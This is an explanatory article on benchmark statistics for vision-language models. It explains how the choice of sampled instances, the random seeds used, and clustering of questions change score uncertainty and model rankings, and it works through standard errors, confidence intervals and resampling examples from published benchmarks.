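# How the Choice of Test Instances Changes Multimodal Benchmark Scores and Rankings

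## Why multimodal models are tested on samples, and what a seed controls

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text and returns text. Someone might give it a photo of a receipt and ask for the total. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) places such models in a wider family of multimodal models, which accept two or more kinds of input. Most of the research concerns images and text, but some models also take audio, video or point clouds (sets of positions in three-dimensional space).

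People compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions with reference answers. A full benchmark can be slow and expensive to run, so evaluators often use a random sample of it. A different sample will give somewhat different scores, and perhaps a different ranking, even though the models are the same.

### How instance results become one score

A benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of an image, video or document, a question about it, and a rule for scoring the answer. Duan and colleagues' toolkit, VLMEvalKit, runs more than 80 multimodal benchmarks, and nearly all their questions are multiple-choice, yes-or-no or open-ended. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the software first looks for an exact match between the answer and the options. Many models ignore the requested format and reply in a full sentence, so the evaluator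 can use a language model to decide which option is closest to the reply. Open-ended answers need looser scoring rules. Some benchmarks use approximate text matching, and others have GPT-4 grade how close the answer is in meaning to the reference.

Each instance ends up with a number, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark score is the average of these numbers:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

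Here n is the number of instances and sᵢ is the result on instance i. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses this definition to test how well models perform on distorted images.

A model that guesses randomly among four options scores 25% on average, which is the chance level. Duan and colleagues offer a stricter mode for multiple-choice questions. In this mode, the software asks a question with N options N times, moving the options round by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Random guessing on four options then scores about 0.4%, but each question requires four answers instead of one.

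Leaderboards often average again across benchmarks. Duan and colleagues put eight benchmarks on a common scale of 0 to 100 and rank models by the mean. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the benchmarks in its toolkit the same way. At the end of February 2025, the first model on Duan and colleagues' general leaderboard had 77.7 points and the tenth had 75.2, so errors of a point or two could reorder much of that list.

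### What makes testing expensive

The pool is the full set of instances an evaluator could use, and the batch is the set they actually use. Evaluators keep the batch smaller than the pool mainly to reduce the cost of inference, which is running the model to get its answers.

Models process text and images in small units called tokens, and answers that involve more tokens take more computation. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) points out that a high-resolution image and a long stretch of written reasoning can together exceed tens of thousands of tokens per instance. Some reasoning models write more than 32,000 tokens per answer. A test of reading text in images can hold over 100,000 instances, so one pass can require generating over 3 billion tokens. The paper also cites a report that evaluation took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the post-training of OLMo3, a language model, and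 argues that image input adds to this burden.

Testing on video is even more expensive. *HPP* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions about long videos, estimates that an hour of video takes 1.08 million input tokens (300 × 3,600) at the common rate of one frame per second and roughly 300 tokens per frame. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), which tests whether video models can keep count of simple events, reports spending $3,661.78 on 37,924 trials. Runs at about one frame per second cost $19.02, while runs at 16 frames per second cost $1,348.43.

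This work repeats for every task in a suite. Zhang and colleagues found that a full run became time-consuming once their toolkit passed 50 datasets. They doubt that an evaluation can combine wide coverage, low cost and freedom from contamination (test questions leaking into training data).

Human labour is also expensive, but it limits the size of the pool more than the size of the batch. For *VideoZeroBench* (2026), annotators spent 5 to 10 minutes on each question and its evidence, and two rounds of checking took another 3 to 5 minutes each, for a total of about 200 person-hours. *OmniCompass* (2026), another video benchmark, needed about 1,800. Automation can sharply reduce both cost and time. *MMBench-Live* (2026) puts the cost of building 6,000 instances by hand at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and the time at one to two months, compared with about $30 and one to two hours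 for an automated pipeline. In a manual check, 96% of the pipeline's answers were correct. Where people still write the questions, pools tend to stay small, and even a complete benchmark contains only a modest selection of the possible questions.

Saxena and colleagues tested each model in 135 settings, which were clean images, no image, and 133 distortions. Using the full pools would have required about 943,000 answers per model. They instead used a fifth of each pool, which required about 189,000: 869 of 4,329 instances from MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 532 of 2,658 from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. They stratified the sample by taking the same share from every question category or subject, and they used a single seed, 42, so that every model got the same instances in every setting.

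On the clean MMBench images, Molmo2-4B scored 88.5%, while Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B both scored 88.4%. In a batch of 869, one question is worth about 0.12 percentage points, so a single question separates the first model from the other two. It is impossible to tell from this run how the models would have scored with seed 43. That matters little for the study's purpose of finding which distortions do the most damage, but it matters to anyone who reads these scores as a ranking.

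*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* makes a more drastic cut with MLLM-IC-mini, a small version that has 50 question-answer pairs for each capability, or 8.4% of the full set. On eight consumer graphics cards, evaluating DeepSeek-VL took 6.3 hours instead of 75, and evaluating LLaVA took 5.1 hours instead of 60.7. Evaluation time fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of instances.

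Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, used five seeds where Saxena and colleagues used one. Each seed drew 100 instances from each of 15 public benchmarks, one of which, the counting part of BLINK, holds only 120 in all. Park and Kim then merged the draws, removed the duplicates and ran every model once on the resulting 6,238 instances. The five seeds made the batch larger, but they produced one score per model and so no direct reading of how much a score changes from seed to seed. (Other evaluators select instances by a rule, for instance by how well each one separates strong models from weak ones.)

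### Three kinds of seed

To pick a batch at random, a computer runs a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a colleague with the same code, pool and seed will get the same batch. The seed's value is arbitrary, so 42 is no better than 43.

Several random seeds can affect an evaluation. The sampling seed fixes which instances go into the batch. The decoding seed fixes the random choices made while the model generates an answer. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the decoding seed has little effect. The training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the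 order of the examples, so changing it produces a different model.

Software does not always separate these. Saxena and colleagues list a sampling seed of 42, an unrelated generation seed that is also 42, and a seed of 1234 for the image distortions. In the toolkit lmms-eval, one `--seed` option sets the random number generators of Python and the libraries NumPy and PyTorch, according to its *User Guide*. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate options for limiting the number of instances and for shuffling them.

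The wording in papers is no more reliable. Take three reports on how much results vary across seeds:

- The appendix "Seed Variance" in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) concerns decoding. The evaluators ran one model three times on the same instances at temperature 0, and the scores barely moved. They warn that such runs leave out the larger source of uncertainty, which is the choice of instances.
- "Seeded Sample Variance Analysis" in *DERELAB* (2026), a text-only reasoning benchmark, concerns sampling. Eight models answered 20 separately seeded draws of the test data.
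- The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, presents its models as "reliable across seeds", and there the seeds are training seeds. Better training data cut the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, from 2.47 points to 0.82.

A low figure for one kind of variation is no evidence about the other two. The term "sampling seed" can also mislead, because choosing the next token at random is called sampling too. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) uses "sampling seeds" to mean decoding seeds, with the instances unchanged. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a text-only paper, does the same, although it reports "evaluation-seed variance" and "training-seed variance" separately. It is safer to check what changed between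 runs than to rely on the label.

A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee the same output, because graphics processors handle requests in batches and the exact arithmetic for each request depends on which others are in its batch. In the agricultural study, two runs with the same decoding seed gave the same text for only about half of the instances.

### The spread of a score, on ten instances

Suppose a model answers a batch of ten instances and gets seven right. Its score is 70%.

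The standard deviation describes how far the individual results lie from their average. Each right answer counts 1 and lies 0.3 above the average of 0.7, and each wrong answer counts 0 and lies 0.7 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10. Dividing by nine gives 0.233, and the square root of that is 0.483, or 48.3 points. The divisor is one less than the number of instances, to correct for calculating the average from the same ten results.

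Evaluators usually care more about the standard error, which is how much the overall score would typically vary if they repeated the sampling. It is smaller than the standard deviation because high and low scores on individual instances partly cancel in an average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of instances, here 48.3 / √10 = 15.3 points.

An evaluator can also measure this movement directly by drawing more batches with other sampling seeds. If two more batches score 50% and 80%, the spread across draws, measured as the standard deviation of 70, 50 and 80, is 15.3 points. These numbers were chosen to match the standard error, and three real draws would seldom agree with it so well. But when the pool is much larger than the batch, the standard error from one batch estimates the spread that many batches would show.

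The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 40% to 100%. If we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The formula is crude with only ten instances. Nine right answers would give an interval reaching almost 110%, and ten would give an interval of zero width.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The computer picks one of the ten recorded results at random, puts it back, and repeats this until it has picked ten. Some results turn up more than once and others not at all, so one resample might score 80% and the next 60%. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the scores again runs from 40% to 100%. The model answers no new questions, so this takes very little computation. The resampling has its own random seed, which rarely matters much.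 In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), early scripts did not fix this seed, and the intervals changed by less than 0.1 points across repeated runs.

### Two questions about the same score

The "true value" depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It can be the score the model would get on the whole pool, or the score it would get on further instances of the same kind, including ones nobody has written yet. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

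The difference can be large. Suppose the ten instances above came from a pool of twelve. Only two remain unseen, so if the model answers consistently, its score on the pool must be 7, 8 or 9 out of 12, which is 58%, 67% or 75%. The interval from 40% to 100% is therefore far too wide as an answer to the first question, but it is still valid as an answer to the second, because finishing the pool would add only two instances to the evidence.

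Real data show the same pattern. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, compares intervals for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a text-only set of science questions. The simple standard error, computed as above, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, an evaluator who runs every question is uncertain only about how consistently the model answers each one. Two models can therefore differ by more than chance would explain on the benchmark, even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions.

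Someone who uses MLLM-IC-mini as a smaller substitute for the full set is asking the first question. A company choosing a model to read its invoices is asking the second, as is usually anyone who says that one model reads charts better than another. Answering the second question also requires assuming that the instances resemble a random draw from the larger population, which no formula can guarantee. For example, *VideoZeroBench*'s annotators set out to write hard questions that would expose the weaknesses of current models. Scores on it may generalize to other questions written with that aim, but are unlikely to generalize to what people ordinarily ask about their videos.

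## Calculating the expected spread before running the test

Before running any model, an evaluator can estimate how much a score will depend on the sampling seed. For questions with right and wrong answers, the estimate requires only the batch size and a rough guess at the model's accuracy.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model can answer a share p of the questions in a very large pool. A randomly drawn instance then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong answer lies p below it, so the average squared distance, known as the variance, is

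p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of right answers in a batch of n has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For seven right answers out of ten, this gives 14.5 points, slightly less than the 15.3 found earlier, because the earlier calculation divided by n − 1 rather than n. The difference soon becomes negligible as batches grow.

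The table uses p = 0.5, which is a safe assumption for planning because the standard error is largest there. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for 100 instances is only 3.0 points.

| Instances in batch | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Standard deviation of the gap between two batches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 3.2 |
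| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 2.2 |

The last column is for one unchanged model that answers two independent batches. Both scores vary, so the standard deviation of the gap between them is √2 times the standard error of either one. With 100 instances per batch, about 18% of pairs of scores would differ by ten points or more. Halving the standard error takes four times as many instances.

Many multimodal tasks give partial credit, such as for how much a predicted box overlaps the correct one. Partial scores lie closer together than zeros and ones, so the accuracy formula above overstates their standard error. Dividing the standard deviation of the recorded results by √n, as in the previous section, works for both partial and zero-or-one scores. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models used the accuracy formula even for fractional scores,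 which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

### Correcting for a limited pool

Evaluators normally draw a batch without replacement, so no instance appears twice. As the batch takes up more of the pool, less of the pool remains unseen, and the batch score has less room to differ from the pool score. For a pool of N instances, the standard error shrinks by the factor

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

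The factor is 1 for a single instance and 0 for the whole pool. It makes little difference to small samples. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reduction in the expected spread of 5% for a tenth of the pool and 29% for half of it.

The robustness study by Saxena and colleagues used 869 of 4,329 MMBench instances, and its best model scored 88.5%. The basic formula gives a standard error of 1.08 points. The correction is √(3,460 / 4,328) = 0.894, which brings it down to 0.97. For two draws with different seeds, the gap between the model's scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The model's lead over the next two was 0.1 points. (All the models answered the same instances, so their scores would partly rise and fall together.)

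The correction applies only if the target is the score on the pool itself. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to shrink benchmarks, uses it in that setting, where every model's result on every instance is fixed and only the choice of instances is random. Miller's target is the score on further questions of the same kind, so the correction does not apply.

The standard error of a score depends heavily on what the score is used to estimate. Park and Kim drew 100 instances at a time from the 120 in the counting part of BLINK. For a model at 50%, the score on one such draw has a standard error of 2.0 points as an estimate of the score on all 120, but 5.0 points as an estimate of how well the model counts objects in similar images.

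### Several questions about one image

The basic formula treats every instance as separate evidence. But if a benchmark has five questions about one blurry photograph, a model that misreads the photograph may get all five wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than five questions about five photographs.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the instances were independent. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, applies it to texts written by the same person, using an approximation that Leslie Kish published in 1965:

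design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions per image, and the correlation r is the share of the variance that comes from differences between images. If r is 0, the questions are effectively independent and the design effect is 1. If r is 1, the model gets either all the questions about an image right or all of them wrong, and the design effect is m. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same standard error.

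For example, *RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks 12 questions about each of 100 pairs of aerial videos, one in visible light and one in infrared. For a model that scores 46%, roughly GPT-5.4's score, the basic formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points on the 1,200 questions. If r were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.1, the standard error 2.1 points and the effective sample size 571. If r were 0.3, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the effective sample size 279.

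The value of r is hard to guess in advance, and measured values vary widely. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for clustering on three text benchmarks. The adjusted error was 1.10 times the unadjusted one on RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has about 16 per passage. On MGSM, which includes each question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28.

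*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a text-only benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and r is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40. Its thousands of questions give about as much precision as 130 independent ones, and the 95% interval for a model scoring 75% widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

An evaluator who draws single questions at random from a fixed pool, and wants only the model's score on that pool, can use the earlier formulas without adjusting for clustering, even if many questions share an image. The design effect applies if the evaluator draws whole images with all their questions, or wants to know how the model would do on new images.

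Clusters are also easy to overlook. *MMBench* (2023) reports 3,217 questions, fewer than the 4,329 instances in Saxena and colleagues' pool. MMBench asks each question several times with the answer options reordered, so the pool may count these copies as separate instances. If it does, their 869 instances probably include some repeats and give a less precise estimate of performance on new questions than the formula suggests.

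Once the results are in, an evaluator can avoid estimating r by resampling whole clusters. Hu and colleagues resample video pairs and keep the 12 questions of each pair together. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, resamples images and keeps each image together with all its captions and altered versions. The paper also warns that SciPy, a common statistics library, cannot infer this grouping from a flat list of results, so the user has to supply it.

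### What stratified drawing gains

Stratifying a sample by question category, as Saxena and colleagues did, prevents any seed from drawing too many questions from a hard category. The score still varies with which questions are drawn within each category. Its variance becomes the average of p(1 − p) within the categories, again divided by n, so stratifying reduces the spread more when accuracy differs more between categories.

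Stratifying by subject category usually reduces the standard error only slightly. On the video questions in *VANTAGE-Bench*, the model Cosmos3-Super scored 75.7% on warehouse scenes, 71.5% on transportation and 55.4% on "smart spaces". If the three groups were equally large, stratifying by them would reduce the standard error by less than 2%, despite the 20-point gap between the best and worst groups. The reduction would be 30% if the model scored 95% on one half of the pool and 25% on the other, but ordinary subject categories seldom separate right answers from wrong ones that well.

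Stratifying is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work and guarantees that every category appears in the right proportion. If the evaluator samples a larger share of some categories than others, each category needs its own calculation. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a text-only benchmark on spotting illicit transactions, calculates its standard errors from each group's pool size, sample size and variance.

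The resampling should follow the same design. *PaintBench* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, resamples problems separately within each task. Its intervals show how far the average would move with different problems, but they don't cover a different choice of tasks.

### Why small batches need a different interval

The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. The approximation is poor when there are few instances or when scores are near 0% or 100%.

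Its second problem is that the evaluator doesn't know p and has to use the observed score instead. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% and the batch has ten instances. The model will get all ten right about 35% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Across all possible results, the "95%" interval contains the true value only 65% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often this happens. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. Because they knew the true accuracy behind each set, they could count how often an interval contained it.

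Even with 100 questions, the normal-approximation 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 50% more often than it should. It did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap interval also missed too often, because it too relies only on the results in the batch. For example, if all ten answers in a batch are right, every resample scores 100% and the interval has zero width.

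Two other methods stayed close to their stated level at all four sizes. The first is the Wilson interval. It goes through the possible true accuracies and asks of each whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that goes with that accuracy instead of the one that goes with the observed score. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

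(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, roughly as if the batch contained two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The second method is Bayesian. It initially treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Standard software can do either calculation in a line or two of code.

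| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 41.6–98.4% | 39.7–89.2% | 39.0–89.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72.2–100% | 71.5–99.8% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% | 88.8–97.8% |

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. They deliberately don't name a minimum safe size, because it depends on the case. For a simple accuracy score, there is little reason to look for one, since the Wilson interval works just as well when there are many questions.

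Clustered questions are harder because a batch can have many questions but only a few images. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered data, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters was reliable at every size, and they knew of no ready-made alternative outside Bayesian statistics. Anglin's later simulations suggest one, which is to reduce the effective sample size slightly further to account for the small number of clusters, then use it in the Wilson formula or the similar Agresti–Coull formula. With 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, the Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the further reduction.

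### Checking the formula against *VANTAGE-Bench*

*VANTAGE-Bench*, which tests models mainly on footage from fixed cameras, provides a large set of published intervals to compare with these calculations. Its evaluators ran 17 models on eight tasks and resampled each model's results on each task 10,000 times. Two of the tasks use plain accuracy, so the formula should apply directly to them.

| Task | Model | Score | 95% interval from the formula | 95% interval from the bootstrap |
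|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions (1,195) | Qwen3-VL-2B | 63.85% | ±2.72 | ±2.76 |
| Video questions (1,195) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.08% | ±2.35 | ±2.38 |
| Spatial pointing (1,005) | Qwen3-VL-2B | 53.13% | ±3.09 | ±3.08 |
| Spatial pointing (1,005) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.90% | ±2.38 | ±2.39 |

The two methods differ by at most 0.1 points for all 17 models on both tasks. An evaluator with a reasonable guess at the scores could have predicted all these intervals before running any model.

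However, both methods assume that the questions are independent, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. The benchmark's video tasks use 854 videos in total, so some of the 1,195 video questions must share a video. The true uncertainty for new videos is probably somewhat larger than the methods estimate.

Interval widths vary much more between tasks than between models. The median interval is ±7.47 points on event verification, where the model decides whether a described event happened in a video, and ±1.00 on referring expressions, where it finds the object that a phrase describes.

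Most of this difference comes from the number of instances, 163 against 3,276. The square root of that ratio is about 4.5, so sample size alone would reduce 7.47 to about 1.7. Most of the rest comes from scoring referring expressions with partial credit. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 73.3 on this task, the accuracy formula would give ±1.5 points, while the bootstrap gives ±1.01.

Event verification uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". For "yes", F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Because macro F1 isn't a simple average over instances, the accuracy formula only approximates its spread. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the formula gives ±5.7 points and the bootstrap gives ±6.26. Even the bootstrap figure may be too small, because Bowyer and colleagues and Anglin both found that ordinary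 bootstrap intervals for F1 tend to be too narrow in small samples. Here, only 59 of the 163 instances are cases where the event did not happen. *VANTAGE-Bench* concludes that a two-point difference is meaningful on referring expressions but not on event verification.

For the tracking task, the evaluators had to use a different resampling unit, the whole track. In each track, the model sees an object marked in the first frame and has to give its position in the frames that follow. The main version has 200 tracks of eight frames each. A model that loses the object in the third frame will probably still be wrong in the fourth, so its results within a track are strongly correlated. Treating all 1,600 frames as independent could have made the intervals too narrow by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8. In a version of the benchmark with 32 frames per track, the factor could reach 5.7.

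Tracks can be related too, because the 200 objects come from 102 videos and objects in the same video share a camera, lighting and background. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, addresses a similar problem with a check that resamples whole video sequences, which groups 681 colonoscopy images into 273 clusters. If the correlation between tracks in the same *VANTAGE-Bench* video were 0.2, resampling by video would make the tracking intervals about 9% wider, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would grow from ±3.3 to about ±3.6 points.

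## Drawing many batches and measuring the spread

An evaluator with results for a large pool can check the formulas above by drawing many batches from those results and measuring how much the scores vary.

### Drawing from stored results

Each model has to answer each question only once. The procedure is:

1. Run every model on the whole pool with the same prompt and settings.
2. Store the results in a table with one row per instance and one column per model. Also keep the raw answers and a label for each image, in case the scoring rule turns out to be faulty or several questions share an image.
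3. Choose a batch size and draw that many rows at random without replacement, using a recorded sampling seed.
4. Average each model's results over those rows and rank the models. All models get the same rows.
5. Put the rows back and repeat with the next seed.

The recorded scores show how much each model's score varies across draws, and the recorded ranks show how often the order of the models changes. Because the answers are fixed, the draws differ only in the choice of instances. A computer can make a thousand draws in seconds. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of benchmark quality, uses 100 draws and compares the order of the models between every pair of draws.

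### Disjoint and overlapping batches

Disjoint batches have no instances in common. An evaluator can make them by shuffling the pool once and cutting it into pieces, so a pool of 1,000 gives ten disjoint batches of 100. The procedure above instead returns the instances to the pool after drawing each batch, so two batches of 100 from that pool share ten instances on average.

The spread across overlapping batches shows how far a batch score tends to lie from the pool score, so it estimates the standard error with the correction for a limited pool. The spread across disjoint batches estimates the uncorrected standard error, which applies to new instances of the same kind. For a model at 50% and a pool of 1,000, the corrected and uncorrected standard errors are 4.7 and 5.0 points with batches of 100, and 1.6 and 2.2 points with batches of 500.

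A benchmark looks more stable than it is when batches are compared with a full benchmark that largely overlaps them. *SEAL* (2026), a text-only method for ranking language models on benchmarks that have become too easy, tested its rankings by drawing roughly half of each benchmark with 30 seeds. The rank correlation with the full benchmark, which is 1 when the order is identical, never fell below 0.90. But each batch made up about half of the benchmark it was compared with. When a benchmark is split into equal halves, the full score is the average of the two halves' scores, so each half's score is twice as far from the other half's score as from the full score. Comparing the two halves with each other would therefore have been a harder test.

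Another mistake is to treat the draws as new evidence. A thousand batches of 100 contain 100,000 results per model, but if the pool has 1,000 instances, those results repeat the same 1,000 answers. Dividing a spread of 4.7 points by √1,000 gives 0.15 points, which measures only how precisely the simulation recovers the pool score, a number the evaluator could calculate exactly from the table. As an estimate of performance on new instances, the pool score still has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

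A benchmark that generates its questions by program can avoid most of the overlap by making a new set for every seed. *DERELAB* used 20 seeds and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models and test conditions rather than from the draw. The correlation also rises when the models are further apart, so it is hard to interpret alone, and the spread in points is more useful for comparing two models. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.949 would be compatible with a spread across draws of 4.6 points, nearly that of a 100-question test at 50% accuracy.

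### A thousand batches from VPBench

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct multimodal experiment. It tests models on visually prompted tasks, in which the question refers to markers drawn on the image. In relative depth, the model picks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In semantic correspondence, one image has a marked reference point, such as the tip of an animal's ear, and the model picks the matching point from those marked in a second image.

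Both tasks come from *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,807 multiple-choice questions covering 14 tasks and split about evenly between validation and test sets. Each task therefore has few questions in either set. Semantic correspondence, for example, has 139 validation and 140 test questions, according to *VipAct* (2024), a study of tool use by vision-language models.

Feng and colleagues' relative-depth set seems to be even smaller. All the scores in their table are multiples of 1/85, which suggests 85 questions, and 85 plus 139 equals the 224 BLINK samples they mention. If so, each question is worth about 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie for second place with 77.65%, or 66 correct answers, and GPT-4.1 is sixth with 75.29%, or 64 correct answers.

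To get larger pools, Feng and colleagues built VPBench from two existing datasets with the same kinds of task. Its 35,088 annotated images include the same images repeated with different styles of marker. Dividing by the 16 styles gives about 2,200 distinct instances, or roughly 1,100 per task if the two tasks have similar numbers of images. *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, a blog post on the same work by Feng, Lian and colleagues, gives a consistent figure, describing VPBench as around ten times the size of BLINK's sets.

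They then drew 1,000 batches of 100 instances from each of three pools: VPBench relative depth, VPBench semantic correspondence, and MME, an older benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images without markers. They ranked nine models on every batch:

- four closed-source models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o
- five open models: Gemma 3-4B, InternVL3-8B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B

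Drawing the batches from stored results would require about 20,000 answers in total for the two VPBench tasks, while running the models again for each batch would require 1.8 million.

Feng and colleagues report that the draws can produce "a complete change in rankings" on both VPBench tasks. They plot the ranks for the first ten batches and, in a second chart, the standard deviation averaged over the nine models. They call this deviation "considerably larger" for the marked tasks than for MME but give no numbers in the text.

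"Complete" should not be taken to mean that any model can finish anywhere. On the full semantic-correspondence pool, the scores were:

| Model | Full-pool score | Expected spread for batches of 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 5.0 |
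| InternVL3-8B | 36.9% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3% | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 30.7% | 4.6 |

The last column uses the accuracy formula. The correction for the limited pool would lower each value by about 5%.

If two models' errors were unrelated, the gap between their scores on a batch would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Flash would then outscore Pro in roughly 40% of batches, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B would outscore InternVL3-8B in slightly more. Real models tend to fail on the same instances, which makes these reversals somewhat rarer, but the two models in each pair still have nearly even chances of scoring higher. Pro's lead over Gemma is more than five times the standard deviation of their gap, so Gemma would probably not outscore Pro in any of a million batches.

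A larger benchmark would not reliably rank every pair of models either. With around 1,100 instances, the standard error from drawing new instances is about 1.4 points for each of the two Gemini models, whose scores differ by 1.2 points.

### Whether marked images are unusually fragile

Feng and colleagues conclude from the larger spread that visually prompted benchmarks need more instances than other visual tasks. They attribute the spread partly to accuracy, writing that models typically score 30–60% on tasks like BLINK's and 80–90% on more mature tasks. Accuracy near 50% does widen the spread, because the sampling variance of a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, but the markers may also contribute.

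One of their models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, allows a direct comparison. *Blink* (2025), an image-processing paper unrelated to the BLINK benchmark, gives the model's MME scores as 1,638.16 out of 2,000 for perception and 598.57 out of 800 for cognition, which together are 80% of the available points. MME has two questions per image and awards points for the share of questions answered correctly plus the share of images with both answers right. The second share can't exceed the first, and for a given accuracy it is lowest when no image has two wrong answers. The model's accuracy, averaged over MME's tasks, must therefore be between 80% and 87%. For batches of 100, that implies a spread of 3.4 to 4.0 points.

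The same model scored 36.3% on semantic correspondence, which implies a spread of 4.8 points. The difference in accuracy alone therefore makes the spread 20–40% larger on the marked task, apart from any effect of the markers.

If each stored result is 0 or 1 and every instance is equally likely to enter a batch, the formula with the correction for a limited pool is exact. Over many draws, the spread then depends only on the model's score on the pool (p), the batch size and the pool size. A marked task and an unmarked one with the same three numbers have the same spread, however strange the images are. So if the experiment scored plain accuracy and reused fixed answers, p(1 − p) accounts for all the excess spread over MME, apart from a small effect of pool size.

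The 30–60% range also describes only one of the two tasks well, semantic correspondence, where seven of the nine models fall within it. On BLINK's relative-depth questions, the scores in Feng and colleagues' own table run from 52.94% to 89.41%, and every model but Gemma scores above 70%. These questions have two options, so 30–60% would mean performance near or below the chance level of 50%. The range better fits average scores across all of BLINK's tasks in 2024, when Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4V, the best model they tested, scored 51.26%.

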